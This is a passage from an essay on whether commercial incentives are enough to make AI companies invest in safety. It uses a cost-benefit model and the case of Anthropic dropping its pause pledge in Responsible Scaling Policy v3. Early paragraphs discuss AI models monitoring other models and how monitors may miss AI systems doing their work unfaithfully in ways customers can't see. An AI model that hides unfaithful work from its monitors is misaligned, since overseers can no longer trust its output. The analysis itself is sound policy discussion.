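Boaz Barak points out in a 2026 essay that models can monitor other models. This is some of the best support for the view that incentives are enough, although Barak himself is less optimistic. Monitoring raises $q$. The gain $G$ also grows as customers delegate more important work, since nobody can use an AI system to run a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. A company that wants to sell systems for such work would have to solve much of the alignment problem first. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument well.

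On the other side, plex's 2026 argument about product alignment gives a reason to doubt that companies will look hard for faults that customers can't see. Evan Hubinger's 2025 essay suggests why monitoring may not find those faults. If no one can establish whether a system did its work faithfully, developers can't tell whether the monitor judged it correctly, and customers may be wrongly satisfied with both.

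The critics have the easier case to make. Commercial incentives are enough only if monitoring keeps up with every dangerous kind of conduct, so a single serious gap could prove the critics right. But they haven't shown that monitoring will fail, and each improvement in monitoring strengthens the case that commercial incentives are enough.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Competition can also change what a company is willing to pay for. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safety and security measures Anthropic would need at each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply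 with the necessary safety procedures."

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version, which no longer includes the pledge (Anthropic, 2026). Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and the board approved the change unanimously, according to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Slashdot's summary of a TIME report. In place of the pledge, the company promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and it announced measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

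Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for narrowing its safety pledge. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that the company also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

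The model can include this by adding $d$, the value of the business a company loses to its rivals while it pauses. A company acting alone pauses only if $qG > c + d$. Suppose the return from pausing is $60 million, the direct cost is $50 million and the lost business is worth $100 million. The company won't pause alone, because the return is less than the combined cost and loss of $150 million. If all its rivals paused too, $d$ would be close to zero and pausing would be worthwhile.

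Anthropic's argument is about more than lost profit. If rivals would build the same dangerous systems anyway, a pause by one company may do little for safety, so even a company that cared only about $S$ might decide against it. The revision therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic put profit ahead of safety, but the company did face that conflict. A week earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei had admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits.

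The old pledge may also have been weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says the new version basically replaces hard commitments with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. He still thinks dropping the pledge openly was more honest than quietly breaking it later would have been.

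The revision is good evidence that commercial competition can weaken a safety commitment, even at a company that wanted to keep one. Anthropic's new promise requires it to match its rivals' safety efforts, so how much it has to do depends on how much they do. It can match only the efforts it knows about, so the promise puts less pressure on the company where its rivals' work is hidden.
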